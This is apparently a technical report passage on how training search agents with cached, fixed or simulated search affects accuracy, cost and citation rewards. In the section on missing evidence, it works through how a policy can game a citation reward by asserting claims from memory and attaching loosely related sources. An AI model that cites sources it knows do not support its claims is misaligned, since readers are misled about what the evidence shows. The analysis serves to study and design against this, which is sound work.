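Zhao and colleagues tested how much the gaps in the 2018 dump affect training. They compared the supporting documents for three sets of questions, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, with the dump, and found that 295,331 were missing. Adding them produced a repaired corpus. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B on the same 9,000 questions with each corpus, using four versions of GRPO:

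- Search-R1 rewards only the final answer.
- GiGPO also compares individual steps that different rollouts take from similar situations.
- IGPO also rewards a search if it makes the correct answer more probable.
- Tree-GRPO branches several rollouts from a shared beginning and compares the branches.

The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over five sets of test questions. Every model in it had access to the repaired corpus during the test.

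| Method | Trained on the original corpus | Trained on the repaired corpus | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.7 | 49.5 | 5.8 |
| GiGPO | 44.1 | 47.2 | 3.1 |
| IGPO | 43.7 | 49.1 | 5.4 |
| Tree-GRPO | 42.6 | 44.6 | 2.1 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that repairing the corpus matters more than the choice of algorithm, which is true for some comparisons in the table. After training on the repaired corpus, the best and worst methods are 4.9 points apart. Repairing the corpus improved Search-R1 and IGPO by more than that, but GiGPO and Tree-GRPO by less. After training on the original corpus, the methods are only 1.5 points apart, and the repair improved every method by more than that. Each result is a single score with no margin of error for differences between training runs, so the smaller gaps may not mean much.

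The corpus made a larger difference at test time. Models trained on the original corpus scored about 7 points higher when tested on the repaired one, with no further training. Search-R1 also rose from third among the methods when training and testing both used the original corpus to first when both used the repaired one.

An unanswerable question can distort GRPO training if some rollouts guess the right answer, whereas if every rollout fails, every advantage is zero. Search-R1 answered 1,697 of the 3,321 unanswerable questions correctly at least once. For 831 of those, all eight rollouts were correct. The other 866 had a mixture of right and wrong answers, so the trainer rewarded some rollouts over others when the difference was probably a lucky guess. LiteResearcher's filter would keep questions like these 866, since it selects those with between one and seven correct attempts.

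Removing the unanswerable questions nearly eliminated the difference in scores between the two corpora. The largest remaining gap was 1.0 point, although the paper's main table and appendix are inconsistent about which corpus produced the higher scores. Search-R1 then scored about 46 percent after training on either corpus. A developer who cannot find the missing documents can therefore recover part of the loss by dropping the unanswerable questions. Search-R1 still did better with all 9,000 questions and a complete corpus, perhaps because it had more examples to learn from.

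The study gives little support for the idea that gaps in the training corpus prepare agents for the live web, where evidence is sometimes missing too. Zhao and colleagues also tested the models on the original corpus, with all its gaps. Search-R1 and IGPO scored about 4 points higher if they had trained on the repaired corpus, GiGPO scored 0.9 points higher, and Tree-GRPO was almost unchanged.

The study also compared a smaller set of questions with a larger one, using a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Search-R1 scored 46.3 percent after five passes through 9,000 questions and 43.3 percent after one pass through 45,000. IGPO, however, scored only 14.6 percent with the smaller set and 38.6 percent with the larger one. More questions seem to make training more stable without necessarily improving the best result. Search-R1's score also fell, from 49.5 to 43.3 percent, when the limit on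 tool calls rose from 4 to 32 in both training and testing.

All of these experiments reward short answers and use local search. Zhao and colleagues write that live search would have cost too much for their roughly 100 runs.

### How missing evidence distorts a citation reward

With a citation reward, unlike an answer reward, the policy cannot earn full marks for stating a true fact in a report if the corpus lacks the evidence for it.

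Suppose the uncited ridership claim in the tram report is true, but no page in the corpus confirms it. The policy can no longer raise the citation reward from 0.80 to 0.95 by citing a good source, but it can still get 0.93 by deleting the claim.

A rubric changes that calculation. Zhu and colleagues give the rubric a weight of 0.5 in the total reward and citations a weight of 0.2, and their rubrics have seven criteria on average. Suppose one of seven equally important criteria asks about ridership, and the judge gives credit for any report that mentions the drop. The effect on the total reward, compared with leaving the claim uncited, is as follows:

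| Treatment of the ridership claim | Citation reward | Change in total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 0.93 | −0.045 |
| Cite a related page that the judge considers no support | 0.80 | 0 |
| Cite a related page that the judge considers partial support | 0.90 | +0.020 |
| Cite a page that fully supports it | 0.95 | +0.030 |

The last option is unavailable, so the policy's best choice is to state the claim from memory and cite the closest page. If the judge rejects the page, there is no penalty as long as the page is on topic, and if the judge is lenient, the policy earns a reward. The policy therefore practices finding sources that look good enough.

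Omitting an unsupported claim is often right, and an agent that learns to do this across subjects will be more reliable on the live web. But if the corpus consistently lacks certain kinds of evidence, such as recent figures or local news, the agent may learn to avoid those subjects, or to cite badly when covering them, even though a live search would find good sources.

Long reports with missing evidence will usually differ in how many claims they omit and how many weak sources they attach, so nearly every group of them will push the policy in some direction, whereas a group of equally wrong short answers cancels out. The size of this effect in practice is uncertain, since Zhao and colleagues did not train with a citation reward.

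### Writing the questions from the corpus

A developer can start with the documents and write questions that those documents answer, instead of finding evidence for existing questions. Zhu and colleagues do this with what they call an evidence tree.

Each tree of questions starts with a topic from Wikipedia or OpenScholar. The topic is turned into a broad question, and the program retrieves documents about it. A language model reads the documents and proposes narrower questions. For each one, the program searches the corpus again and the model selects the documents that help answer it. Questions with no supporting documents are left out of the tree. The process repeats to a depth of three levels and produces about 55 questions per tree.

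The model then works upward from the narrowest questions, merging their content into one research question and a rubric. It keeps about five of the narrowest questions and discards the rest as minor or repetitive. On average, 58 percent of a rubric's criteria are factual and have supporting documents. The others concern comparison and reasoning, so they have no documents of their own.

A second model, GPT-5.1, checks that the evidence supports the criteria and that the question asks for what the rubric rewards. Of 9,838 trees, it dropped 7.9 percent and revised 91.5 percent, leaving 9,064 training pairs. Because it revised so many, the rubrics might depend more on GPT-5.1 than on the trees. However, when Zhu and colleagues repeated the revision with an open model, DeepSeek-V3.2, the trained agent performed almost equally well.

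During training, the agent uses three local tools: a Wikipedia search, a tool that returns the full text of a Wikipedia article, and an OpenScholar search. These cover the same collections as the trees, so evidence for the factual criteria should be available. The agent can still make other claims that the corpus does not support. After training, its average score with live tools was close to DR Tulu's.

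To test the rubrics directly, Zhu and colleagues took reports on 750 questions and made a corrupted copy of each by changing three to five facts, such as names, dates and years. A good rubric should score the original higher. Rubrics from evidence trees did so for 93.87 percent of the pairs, compared with 86.80 percent for rubrics that a model wrote from the question and some search results. The difference of 7.07 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.20 to 8.93.

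The comparison may favour the evidence trees somewhat, because the agent that wrote the reports had trained on those trees. It had learned to include the facts that these rubrics check, so changes to those facts were easier to catch. The test also doesn't measure whether a rubric detects citations attached to the wrong sentences, only whether it detects false statements.

The main drawback of this method is that the corpus shapes the questions. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that training on Wikipedia and scientific papers may not prepare an agent for clinical, legal or private business research, or for subjects that change quickly. People also ask about things that no encyclopedia covers, and they often word their questions without knowing what evidence exists.

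Questions written from the corpus also nearly always have an answer in it, so the agent gets little practice at reporting that it found no good source. A developer could add questions whose evidence is deliberately missing and reward the agent for saying it found none. DR Tulu's formula allows this, because a sentence saying, for example, that the search found no ridership figures needs no citation and can get full marks. The rubric for those questions would also have to reward such statements, or the agent would still score higher by guessing.

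## Recording live search results and replaying them

Unlike a fixed corpus, a fetch cache uses a live search engine, recording its results and replaying them. The policy trains on real rankings and real pages, and the developer pays for each only once. But the cache can only answer requests that have been made before, and the policy keeps generating new ones during training.

### The request, the key and the saved response

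The cache first normalizes each request to remove trivial differences. If a search for "Tram line opening year" asks for five results, the cache puts the query in lower case, removes extra spaces and lists the settings in a fixed order. For a page read, it also strips tracking codes from the web address.

Too much normalization merges requests that should stay separate. Removing quotation marks turns a search for an exact phrase into an ordinary one, and sorting the words makes "trains from Oslo to Bergen" the same query as "trains from Bergen to Oslo". Converting to lower case is harmless for most queries but not for web addresses, because some servers return different pages for addresses that differ only in capitalization. In *MTA-Agent*, Peng, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images by searching the web. Their cache converts every part of a request to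 lower case, including addresses, so two such pages would share one entry.

The cache then forms a key, which it uses to look up the saved response. The key should contain everything that can change the response: the tool, the normalized query, the number of results, the language and region, any date limit, and the version of the page extractor. It should also contain a date label for the whole snapshot, which the developer picks at the start of a run. If the key used the current date instead, every saved result would become unreachable at midnight.

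Peng and colleagues also put the training question in the key. They store raw results as well as summaries that a model wrote with the question in mind, and a summary for one question may omit what another one needs. Including the question lowers the hit rate, since the same query under a different question no longer matches the summary. For a citation reward, returning the raw text is safer. If the evidence store holds a summary, the judge checks the report against another model's wording, and can accept a mistake in the summary as support.

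The saved record for the tram search might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Key | Web search, "tram line opening year", five results, English, snapshot of 1 September |
| Result list | Five links in their original order, with titles and snippets |
| Page text | The raw page behind each link, and the extract that the agent reads |
| Capture times | 14:05 for the list, 14:06 for the pages |
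| Content hashes | One for each page, calculated from its text |
| Status | Whether each site returned the page, refused the request or timed out |

The list and the pages need separate capture times because a page can change after the list is saved. If the cache saves the list on Monday and a page on Thursday, the snippet may contain a sentence that is no longer on the page. Fetching the pages straight after the list mostly prevents this, although it uses resources on pages that agents may never open. The hashes identify the exact version of each page, as they do in a fixed corpus.

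The developer also has to decide how long an entry stays valid. Within a training run, the simplest choice is to let nothing expire, since otherwise two rollouts in one group could read different versions of a page. Between runs, news and prices need refreshing far more often than encyclopedia articles. The earlier figures on page changes suggest that even a monthly refresh would introduce many differences. Each refresh should create a new snapshot and keep the old one, because earlier reports cite the old text.

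### Answers to a cache miss

When an agent requests something that isn't in the cache, the training setup can forward the request to the live web, return an error, or return the nearest saved result, and the policy learns something different from each.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WeAgent-MMSearch*, cache search responses and forward requests that miss the cache to the live web. Their agent, built at Tencent, searches for text and images, and they added the cache because a few slow searches could hold up a whole group of rollouts. The cache saves successful responses from data collection and training, and returns one only if the normalized request matches exactly. All the machines that run rollouts read from the same stable snapshot, which the developers refresh occasionally so that it doesn't become a fixed corpus.

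This design lets the policy explore freely and always returns real results for a new query. But the evidence in one report can come from different dates. A saved page from March and a live page from September may give different ridership figures, and a report that states both can get full marks for citations because each figure matches its own source. Two rollouts that send the same new query may also get different live results, unless the cache saves the first response and returns it to the rest of the group.

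Live responses may also take longer to arrive than saved ones, which are immediate. Liu and colleagues stop any rollout that exceeds a time limit and exclude it from training. A rollout with many queries that aren't in the cache spends longer waiting, so it is more likely to be excluded, and the policy could end up learning mostly from searches that were already cached. The size of this effect depends on the time limit. A developer can check for it by comparing the cache hit rates of the excluded rollouts with those of the rest.

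StepFun uses a cache mainly to control costs. Its agent trains with real tools and reuses the results of expensive web searches when a query is identical to an earlier one. Limits on tool calls and total rollout length keep other costs predictable.

A setup that instead returns an error for any uncached query never accesses the web, so it costs nothing and gives the same response every time. But the policy gets a lower reward for wording that isn't in the cache. Suppose four rollouts search for the tram line's ridership, and three use a saved query, find a good source and get a reward of 0.95. The fourth words its query differently, gets an error, deletes the claim and receives 0.93. Despite the small gap, GRPO gives the fourth rollout an advantage of −1.73, which discourages the new wording even if it would have worked better on the live web.

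The wording of the error matters too. If the tool returns "no results found", the agent may reasonably write that no ridership figures exist, and that sentence can get full marks for citations even though the search never ran. A "search unavailable" message gives the agent no reason to draw that conclusion.

Returning the nearest saved result avoids most errors. Peng and colleagues represent queries as vectors and return the closest saved entry if its cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction, exceeds 0.75. Otherwise the agent gets a tool error. But similar queries can be about different facts. A search for ridership in 2020 may return the saved results for 2019, and the policy then learns that precise wording makes little difference. Their keys also contain the training question, so two very different queries about one question could count as similar if the comparison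 covers the whole key.

A wrong match distorts a citation reward less than an answer reward, because the judge reads the text the agent cites. Results for 2019 don't support a claim about 2020, but citing them may still earn full precision because they are on topic.

Peng and colleagues built their cache from the tool calls of the agent that wrote their training questions and from rollouts in earlier experiments. The agent had already looked up the evidence for each question, averaging 9.3 tool calls per question, so building the cache took little extra work. The researchers then trained Qwen3-VL-8B on the same questions, once with saved responses and once with live ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

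| Benchmark | Before training | Trained with saved responses | Trained with live tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMSearch-Plus | 18.4 | 27.6 | 26.8 |
| HR-MMSearch | 32.1 | 43.6 | 47.5 |
| BrowseComp-VL | 35.9 | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| MMSearch | 57.1 | 76.5 | 79.4 |
| FVQA | 64.2 | 71.3 | 73.1 |
| The researchers' own test set | 11.8 | 15.2 | 20.8 |
| Average | 36.6 | 46.3 | 48.7 |

Training with saved responses gained 9.8 points, about 81 percent of the 12.1 points gained with live training. The largest gap was 5.6 points on the researchers' own test set, equal to ten of its 178 questions. Peng and colleagues stress that replay also beat live training on two older sets of questions, where the average was 44.1 percent, but both the questions and the search differ in that comparison.

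The paper doesn't report a hit rate, so it is unknown how much misses hurt performance. The effect could be substantial, because the agent stops searching after two failed tool calls in a row. If the same rule applied during training, two consecutive queries without saved results would have ended the search. The benchmarks also score short answers about images, so an agent that lost 2 points of accuracy might have lost more or less than that in citation fidelity.

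Yao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *MM-DeepResearch*, avoid the need for exact query matches by saving pages instead of responses. Before training, they had a GPT model write several likely queries, ran them and stored the resulting pages. They combined these with Wikipedia and a collection of images in a local index. Any new query returns the closest pages in that index, even if they are a poor match. Coverage therefore depends on how similar the GPT model's queries are to those the policy will issue.

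The agent was trained on these saved pages but tested with live search. The eight-billion-parameter version averaged 63.0 percent on six benchmarks, compared with 46.2 percent for the same model before training and 59.6 percent for SenseNova-MARS-8B, another trained search agent. Yao and colleagues also had a second model check and condense live pages, which tend to be long and repetitive, before the agent read them. The results show that recorded pages can be enough to teach a model to search. However, the comparison doesn't include a version of the same agent trained with live search, so it's unclear how much accuracy was lost by using recorded pages.

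| System | What it saves | When a new request gets a saved answer | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Successful search responses | Exact match after normalization | Live search |
| StepFun | Results of expensive web searches | Identical query | Live search |
| Peng and colleagues | Tool responses from earlier rollouts | Similarity above 0.75 | Tool error |
| Yao and colleagues | Pages found with model-written queries | Always, from a local index | Does not arise |

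### How many rollouts replay completely

A rollout replays completely if every response in it comes from the record. One miss is enough to bring back live variation, so the share of complete replays is much lower than the hit rate. If each request is saved with probability *h*, independently of the others, and a rollout makes *n* requests, then:

share of rollouts that replay completely = *h*ⁿ

If 60 percent of requests are saved and a rollout makes four requests, the chance that all four are saved is 0.6⁴, or 13 percent. If 95 percent are saved, the chance is 81 percent. Research agents often make more than four requests, and GRPO compares a group of rollouts, so the table also covers longer rollouts and a group of eight.

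| Hit rate | Rollout with 4 requests | Rollout with 10 requests | Rollout with 25 requests | Group of eight rollouts with 4 requests each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13% | 0.6% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 80% | 41% | 11% | 0.4% | Under 0.1% |
| 95% | 81% | 60% | 28% | 19% |
| 99% | 96% | 90% | 78% | 72% |

Real requests are not independent. The first query usually stays close to the wording of the question, so an earlier rollout has probably sent it already. Later queries depend on what the agent has just read, and a live search after a miss can return new pages that prompt more new queries. Misses therefore tend to cluster, which raises the share of rollouts that replay completely. If all the misses fell in the same 40 percent of rollouts, a hit rate of 60 percent would let the other 60 percent replay completely. The actual share will usually be between 13 and 60 percent, and a developer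 can count it from the logs.

A partial replay can still have a repeatable citation reward if the trainer saves the live responses in the evidence store. However, the developer loses a controlled comparison between reward designs. If two agents train on the same questions with different reward designs and get different live results, any difference between the trained agents may come from the search results rather than the reward designs.

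The savings depend directly on the hit rate:

live searches = all searches × (1 − hit rate)

At $5 per 1,000 searches, the pass through DEEPRUBRIC's questions would cost about $1,450 with a hit rate of 60 percent and $181 with a hit rate of 95 percent, down from $3,626 without replay. The share of groups with a timeout would also fall, from 55 percent in the earlier example to about 28 percent at a 60 percent hit rate and about 4 percent at 95 percent.

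Yao and colleagues write that live search services can easily cost thousands of dollars per training run. Their setup avoids those fees but uses eight H100 GPUs for the local search engine and the judge. Peng and colleagues' run had 100 steps, a batch of 64 and eight attempts at each question, or about 51,200 rollouts. Their agent averaged 2.27 turns on the test questions before training and 4.28 afterwards. Assuming one tool call per turn, replay would have replaced roughly 116,000 to 219,000 calls, worth about $580 to $1,100 at $5 per thousand calls. That is a small saving for one run, but later runs can reuse the cache.

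The hit rate may fall during training, because a cache built from an early policy holds that policy's queries. A policy that learns to search more deeply will search for names and facts that earlier rollouts never found. Even at a constant hit rate of 80 percent, with one request per turn, the increase from 2.27 to 4.28 turns lowers the share of complete replays from 60 to 38 percent.

The hit rate can also rise during training. Reinforcement learning often makes a policy less varied, so that eight rollouts of one question send nearly the same queries, and a cache that includes recent results will then answer more of them. A developer should therefore log the hit rate at every training step, separately for early and late requests in a rollout. The average could be 90 percent even if the rate is only 50 percent for the last searches, which the agent often uses to check a claim before citing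 a source for it.

Adding live results to the cache partway through a run raises the hit rate again. But anyone who wants to repeat the run then needs every version of the cache and a note of which steps used each one.

### Saved errors

A failed request does more harm in a cache than on the live web. If one request in twenty fails at random and the cache is built by requesting 1,000 pages once each, about 50 of its entries will be error pages. On the live web, different pages would fail each time, but with the cache the same 50 fail in every rollout and every pass through the questions, which biases the policy just as a permanently blocked site does.

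Trying each page up to three times before saving an error would leave about one failed page in 8,000, if the failures are independent. Retries don't help with sites that block all automated visitors. For pages on those sites, the record should at least keep the error code, so that the developer can count them and look for other copies.

Peng and colleagues filter out failed responses before caching. They reject responses that are empty or shorter than ten characters, contain phrases such as "api error" or "rate limit exceeded", or have a word like "error", "failed" or "invalid" among their first three words. If several responses share a key, the cache keeps the first valid one, so later lookups always return the same text.

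Filters based on wording can also remove good pages. "Timeout" is on the list of phrases, and an article about basketball may well contain it. A page that begins with "Error correction codes" would fail the check on the first three words. Status codes from the server are a more reliable sign of failure, although some sites return a normal code even when the article is missing.

If the cache contains no failures, the agent never practises recovering from them. StepFun deliberately keeps some examples with empty results or failed tools in its supervised fine-tuning data, as long as the agent then recovers. A developer could do something similar in reinforcement learning by making a small share of saved requests fail on purpose. If a fixed random seed determines the failures for each question, all eight rollouts have the same failures, and a later run can repeat them.

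### Dated archives and leakage

Some questions only make sense as of a certain date. If a training question asks what was known about a company on 1 July, a page from September may reveal the answer, and the policy is then rewarded for citing a source that didn't exist on that date. Researchers who test forecasting agents have studied this kind of leakage closely, because an agent that can look up the outcome of an event doesn't have to forecast it.

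FutureSearch, a company that develops research and forecasting agents, built an environment called RetroSearch from saved web pages. Bosse and colleagues (2025) introduced RetroSearch in *Deep Research Bench* and found that agents performed about as well with it as on the live web. This supports using saved pages to measure how well agents complete research tasks, but the comparison did not test citations.

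Saving the pages does not by itself save their ranking. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) reports that a later forecasting benchmark that uses RetroSearch takes the order of its results from a live Google search, then drops any page outside the saved collection. If a tram derails in August, a June article about the line's brakes may rise to the top of the results and give a strong hint to an agent that is supposed to be searching in July. The same query can also return results in a different order from one run to the next.

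Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) note the same limit in *OWE-Bench*, a benchmark of long engineering tasks. Their agents can search and read a web snapshot dated 1 October 2026 but have no other internet access. Models tested in different months therefore have access to the same web, but Cole and colleagues point out that this controls neither the search rankings nor what a model already learned in training. A cutoff date determines which pages can appear but not their order. Restoring the old ranking would require the old result lists, which a fetch cache has only for queries that somebody sent at the time.

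Wang and colleagues avoid this by ranking their archive without live data. Their 287 questions ask about events that were still undecided on 1 July 2026, such as whether British economic growth would exceed a certain figure. The archive holds about 20.1 million news pages captured before that date and the last earlier version of 684 Wikipedia articles. The search software calculates its word statistics from these documents alone, so a query returns the same list every time and later events can't affect the order.

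Because the archive lacks many company and government pages, Wang and colleagues combine it with live search. If the agent asks for five results, the archive supplies three and the live web at most two. Before the agent sees a live page, a language model reads the current version and judges whether all of its text was public before 1 July. The model isn't shown the question, so it can't favour pages that point to the right answer. The setup withholds any page that contains later information or whose timing is unclear, and doesn't replace it with another. It also hides the search engine's titles, snippets and dates, because the engine generates those at the time of the search. It replaces live Wikipedia pages with their last version before the cutoff.

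In the runs that used only screened web pages, the reviewer withheld 16.0 percent of 302,561 pages, or about 48,400. To test the reviewer, the researchers had the same model review 3,087 pages again with more reasoning. It made the same decision on 95.7 percent of them, but it flagged later information in 14 pages that had passed the quicker review. If that sample is typical, about 1,400 of the 302,561 pages would have leaked later information. The careful review may have missed leaks too, so the true number could be higher.

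The researchers then tested eight models with different sources. They scored the forecasts on a scale where 100 is perfect and a constant forecast of 50 percent gets 50 points. Compared with no search, the archive alone raised the average score by 2.7 points, screened web pages by 3.5, and the combination by 3.4. The combination was not clearly different from either source alone for any single model.

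Wang and colleagues plausibly take the small differences as a sign that screened pages leak little. Screened web search still scored slightly higher than the archive for all eight models, which could come from better coverage or a few leaks. The pattern across subjects suggests that coverage matters. In technology, health and culture, adding web search raised the average gain from 1.7–3.5 points to 4.0–6.3 points. Questions in these subjects often depend on announcements by companies and regulators, which a news archive may not contain. Missing these pages could matter more for a citation reward than for forecasts, because a news report can be enough for a good forecast, but the company's own page is the better source to cite.

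The mixed design isn't fully reproducible. The archive returns the same results every time, but the live half can change, and so can the reviewer's decisions. Saving each screened page with the reviewer's decision would keep both the same for repeated requests. It would also save money, because the reviewer is a language model and would only have to run on new pages.

Public web archives such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine provide ready-made records of web pages, but only for the dates when their software visited them. An archived page also has no working server behind it, so an agent can't use the site's search box. In *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) used the Internet Archive as a model for old web designs. They rebuilt an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop in six versions from different periods and ran them locally, with the same content and tasks in each version.

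Ishmam and Marino found that text-based agents fine-tuned on a single version of a website were brittle when its design changed. Training on successful attempts from several versions raised the success rate of Qwen-3 4B from 20.4 to 37.7 percent. Layout changes should affect most research agents less, because they read extracted text instead of clicking through websites. But a cache also holds only one version of each page, with one set of menus and one extractor's quirks. Since the record includes the raw pages, a developer can run a second extractor over them and switch between the two extracts from one group of rollouts to the next. The policy then has to find the supporting sentence in more than one format, while all the rollouts in a group still read the same text.

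## Training with a simulated search engine

A language model can replace the search engine during training. Unlike a fetch cache, it can return results for any query, so there are no cache misses. It also removes search fees and lets the developer control how good the results are, but the agent may cite pages that don't exist.

### How ZeroSearch trains its simulator

*ZEROSEARCH* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters to imitate Google. To make the training examples, the researchers had a language model answer questions with a real search engine, and saved its queries and the documents it received. A language model then labelled each document "useful" if it contained enough information to answer the query, and "noisy" if it didn't.

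The simulator's prompt specifies five documents of about 30 words each. A developer controls their quality by changing a few words in the prompt from "useful" to "noisy". The prompt also includes the training question and its correct answer, so the simulator can write useful results on subjects it has learned little about. The agent receives only the five documents, not the prompt.

Noisy results become more common during training. At step *i* of *m*:

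probability of noisy results = start + (4^(*i*/*m*) − 1) ÷ 3 × (end − start)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the probability was set to rise from 0 to 75 percent over training, reaching 25 percent at the halfway point and 46 percent after three quarters. The agent is meant to learn how to search first and how to cope with poor results later.

Sun and colleagues compared this schedule with a constant noise probability of 50 percent. The schedule raised the average score from 32.6 to 34.5 percent for Qwen-2.5-3B and from 34.8 to 36.1 percent for LLaMA-3.2-3B. However, the schedule's noise probability never rose above 25 percent for Qwen and 50 percent for LLaMA, so the gains could come from less noise overall rather than from the gradual increase.

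The reward depends only on how many words the agent's answer shares with the correct one. The table shows how Qwen-2.5-3B performed after training with each source of search results. The scores are the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over seven sets of questions. Every agent used Google during the test. The costs are the researchers' estimates for a 12-hour run with about 64,000 searches and a larger policy, Qwen-2.5-7B.

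| Source of results in training | Average score | Estimated cost of searching |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 8.8 | None |
| 3B simulator | 30.5 | $17.70 |
| 7B simulator | 33.5 | $35.40 |
| 14B simulator | 34.5 | $70.80 |
| Google | 32.8 | $586.70 |

The 7B simulator was about as good as Google for training, and the 14B simulator was 1.7 points better. These are single scores with no margin of error, so the order of the top three could change in another run. Fine-tuning the simulators raised the scores, which were 31.4 percent for the 7B model and 31.5 percent for the 14B model with a prompt alone.

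A simulator can plausibly train an agent better than Google does because the simulator's prompt includes the correct answer. Its useful results almost always contain that answer, while a real search may return nothing relevant. The agent therefore gets a clearer signal about when searching helps.

The savings depend on the price of real search. In this estimate, Google results bought through a commercial service cost about $9.17 per 1,000 searches, and the 14B simulator cost about $1.11. A developer who can buy searches at $1 per 1,000 would save nothing with the 14B model. The run had 64,000 rollouts, so the estimate covers only about one search per rollout, with very short results. Simulating the full pages that a research agent reads would require generating far more text.

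A simulated search engine can also return different results for the same query, even with fixed weights, because it generates text partly at random. To make a search exactly repeatable, the developer has to control that randomness or cache the results.

### Moving from the simulator to a real search service

In *CuSearch*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained agents with ZeroSearch's 7B simulator and tested them with both the simulator and a real search service. They studied a version of GRPO that updates the policy on only half of the rollouts, mostly those with more searches. The table compares this method with standard GRPO for Qwen2.5-3B. The scores are again the average percentage of exactly correct answers on seven sets of questions.

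| Training method | Tested with the simulator | Tested with real search |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 44.5 | 40.1 |
| CuSearch | 56.3 | 45.2 |
| Gain | 11.8 | 5.1 |

More than half of the gain disappeared with real search. Shen and colleagues conclude that part of the benefit depends on the kind of results the simulator returns. The four training methods they tested ranked the same in both settings, but the best method's advantage was larger with the simulator.

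Some of the largest drops were on questions that require several facts. On MuSiQue, the CuSearch agent's score fell from 44.9 to 22.2 percent. One possible reason is that the simulator's prompt contains the final answer, so the results of an early query can reveal it before the agent has found the facts that lead to it. A real search engine isn't given the answer. This explanation is untested, but a developer could check it by counting how often the final answer appears in the results of the first search.

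### Constructing a consistent world

ZeroSearch generates each result when the agent searches, so its results may contradict each other. *SearchGym* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) settles the facts before generating the pages.

A program creates fictional people, cities, organizations and other entities and links them according to fixed rules. A person can have only one spouse, for example, and a city can be in only one country. DeepSeek-V3.2 then writes an encyclopedia page about each entity from its list of facts. The model may add plausible detail but no new names, dates, numbers or relationships. Each page gets its own web address.

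The program next checks whether an agent could find the linked pages. It runs 15 queries for each link and keeps the link only if at least five of them return the linked page. It then builds questions from chains of the remaining links. For instance, to name the language spoken in a fictional person's home country, the agent might have to find the person's city, then the country, then the language. Harder questions require comparing the results of two chains or using the answer to one chain as the start of another. The longest chains have 12 links.

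The finished world has about 3,600 pages and more than 41,000 questions, and generating the text cost $50. Since the facts are invented, the agent can't answer from memory. It has one tool that returns snippets with web addresses and another that opens a page.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in this world using GRPO, with a reward for word overlap with the correct answer. They compared the resulting agent with two versions of ASearcher, an agent that another team built on the same model. One version was trained with live web search and the other with local data. All three agents used live Google search for the tests in the table.

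| Agent | GAIA, pass@4 | xbench-DeepSearch, pass@4 | Searches per question | Pages opened per question | Search fees for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchGym | 42.7% | 49.0% | 3.71 | 0.90 | $0 |
| ASearcher, live web | 38.8% | 32.0% | 5.92 | 0.07 | Over $500 |
| ASearcher, local data | 26.2% | 43.0% | 7.03 | 0.03 | $0 |

Pass@4 counts a question as solved if at least one of four attempts is correct. SearchGym's average single-attempt accuracy on GAIA could therefore be anywhere from 10.7 to 42.7 percent. This matters because a user normally gets one report and, if given four, couldn't tell which was right.

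The lead over web-trained ASearcher on GAIA is four of 103 questions. The lead on xbench-DeepSearch is larger, at 17 points, but the locally trained ASearcher also beat the web-trained version there by 11 points, so the web-trained agent is a weak baseline for judging live training in general.

Zhang and colleagues also added 200 steps with real questions and a local copy of Wikipedia to SearchGym's simulated training, so that the agent could adapt to real documents. The $0 in search fees excludes the $50 for generating the simulated world and the cost of the computers.

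For citations, the most interesting difference may be how often the agents opened pages. The SearchGym agent opened nearly one page per question, while web-trained ASearcher opened about one for every 14 questions and otherwise relied on search results. Letting the agent choose its pages seems to have helped SearchGym's accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues trained a version whose search tool returned full pages automatically, it scored 35.9 percent on GAIA, compared with 42.7 percent for the version that chose its pages.

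### Holding back detail from the snippets

A simulator can also encourage page reading directly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes language models that Alibaba's Qwen team trained to predict how search engines, terminals and other software respond to an agent. Search was the hardest of the seven types of software to imitate. The best model scored 37.8 out of 100 for search and 70.1 for tool calls, based on a comparison of its predictions with real responses.

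The team trained search agents in invented worlds instead of imitating the real web. Each of the 1,000 worlds has a database of 300 to 500 rows, such as a ranking of smartphone sales in 2029. Database queries provide the correct answers to the training questions, and the simulator writes search results and pages that fit the data.

The team told the simulator to write snippets that hint at the answer without giving it in full, so the agent had to open pages to get the missing details. The simulator also had to mix highly relevant results with less relevant ones and background material.

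The researchers then compared this training with live training, starting from the same 35-billion-parameter model. They used WideSearch, a set of 200 tasks in which an agent collects facts from the real web and puts them in a table. The score, item F1, combines the share of the agent's table cells that are correct with the share of the required cells that it found. Within the first 60 training steps, item F1 rose from 34.0 percent to 50.3 percent with simulated training and to 45.6 percent with live training.

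Both agents learned to search less, from about 5 searches per rollout to about 3.5. But page reads rose from 2.5 to 4.0 per rollout for the agent trained with simulated search and fell from 2.5 to 1.5 for the agent trained with live search. Real snippets often contained the answer, so the live agent learned to skip the page. The agent trained with the simulator had to read the page to find the answer.

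This matters for citations because a snippet can leave out the date, the source of a figure or a sentence that qualifies the claim. If the evidence store contains only the snippet, the judge doesn't have the missing context either. An agent that has opened the page can check its claim against more text and cite a specific passage. It may still attach the passage to the wrong claim, and WideSearch doesn't test for that error.

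The change in page reads probably comes from the withheld detail, not from the fictional content. A developer could therefore try shortening the snippets from a fixed corpus or fetch cache of real documents. The 4.7-point difference in item F1 is harder to interpret. The two agents must have trained on different questions, since the live web has no answers about invented worlds.

Detailed instructions also mattered when the team trained agents to use other software. Simulated training without such instructions lowered the score on the Tool Decathlon benchmark from 32.4 to 31.5 percent, while training with instructions that introduced errors and incomplete results raised it to 36.1 percent.

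### Invented documents and citation rewards

None of these four studies measured citations. ZeroSearch and CuSearch score answers by exact match, SearchGym uses a judge to compare answers with a reference, and WideSearch scores the contents of a table. *QUEST* (2026) argues that training on questions with a single correct answer leaves out other qualities of good research, including source attribution. The results above show that simulated search can teach an agent to find answers, but its effect on citation fidelity is still unknown.

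There is a specific reason to worry about it: an invented document can fully support an invented claim.
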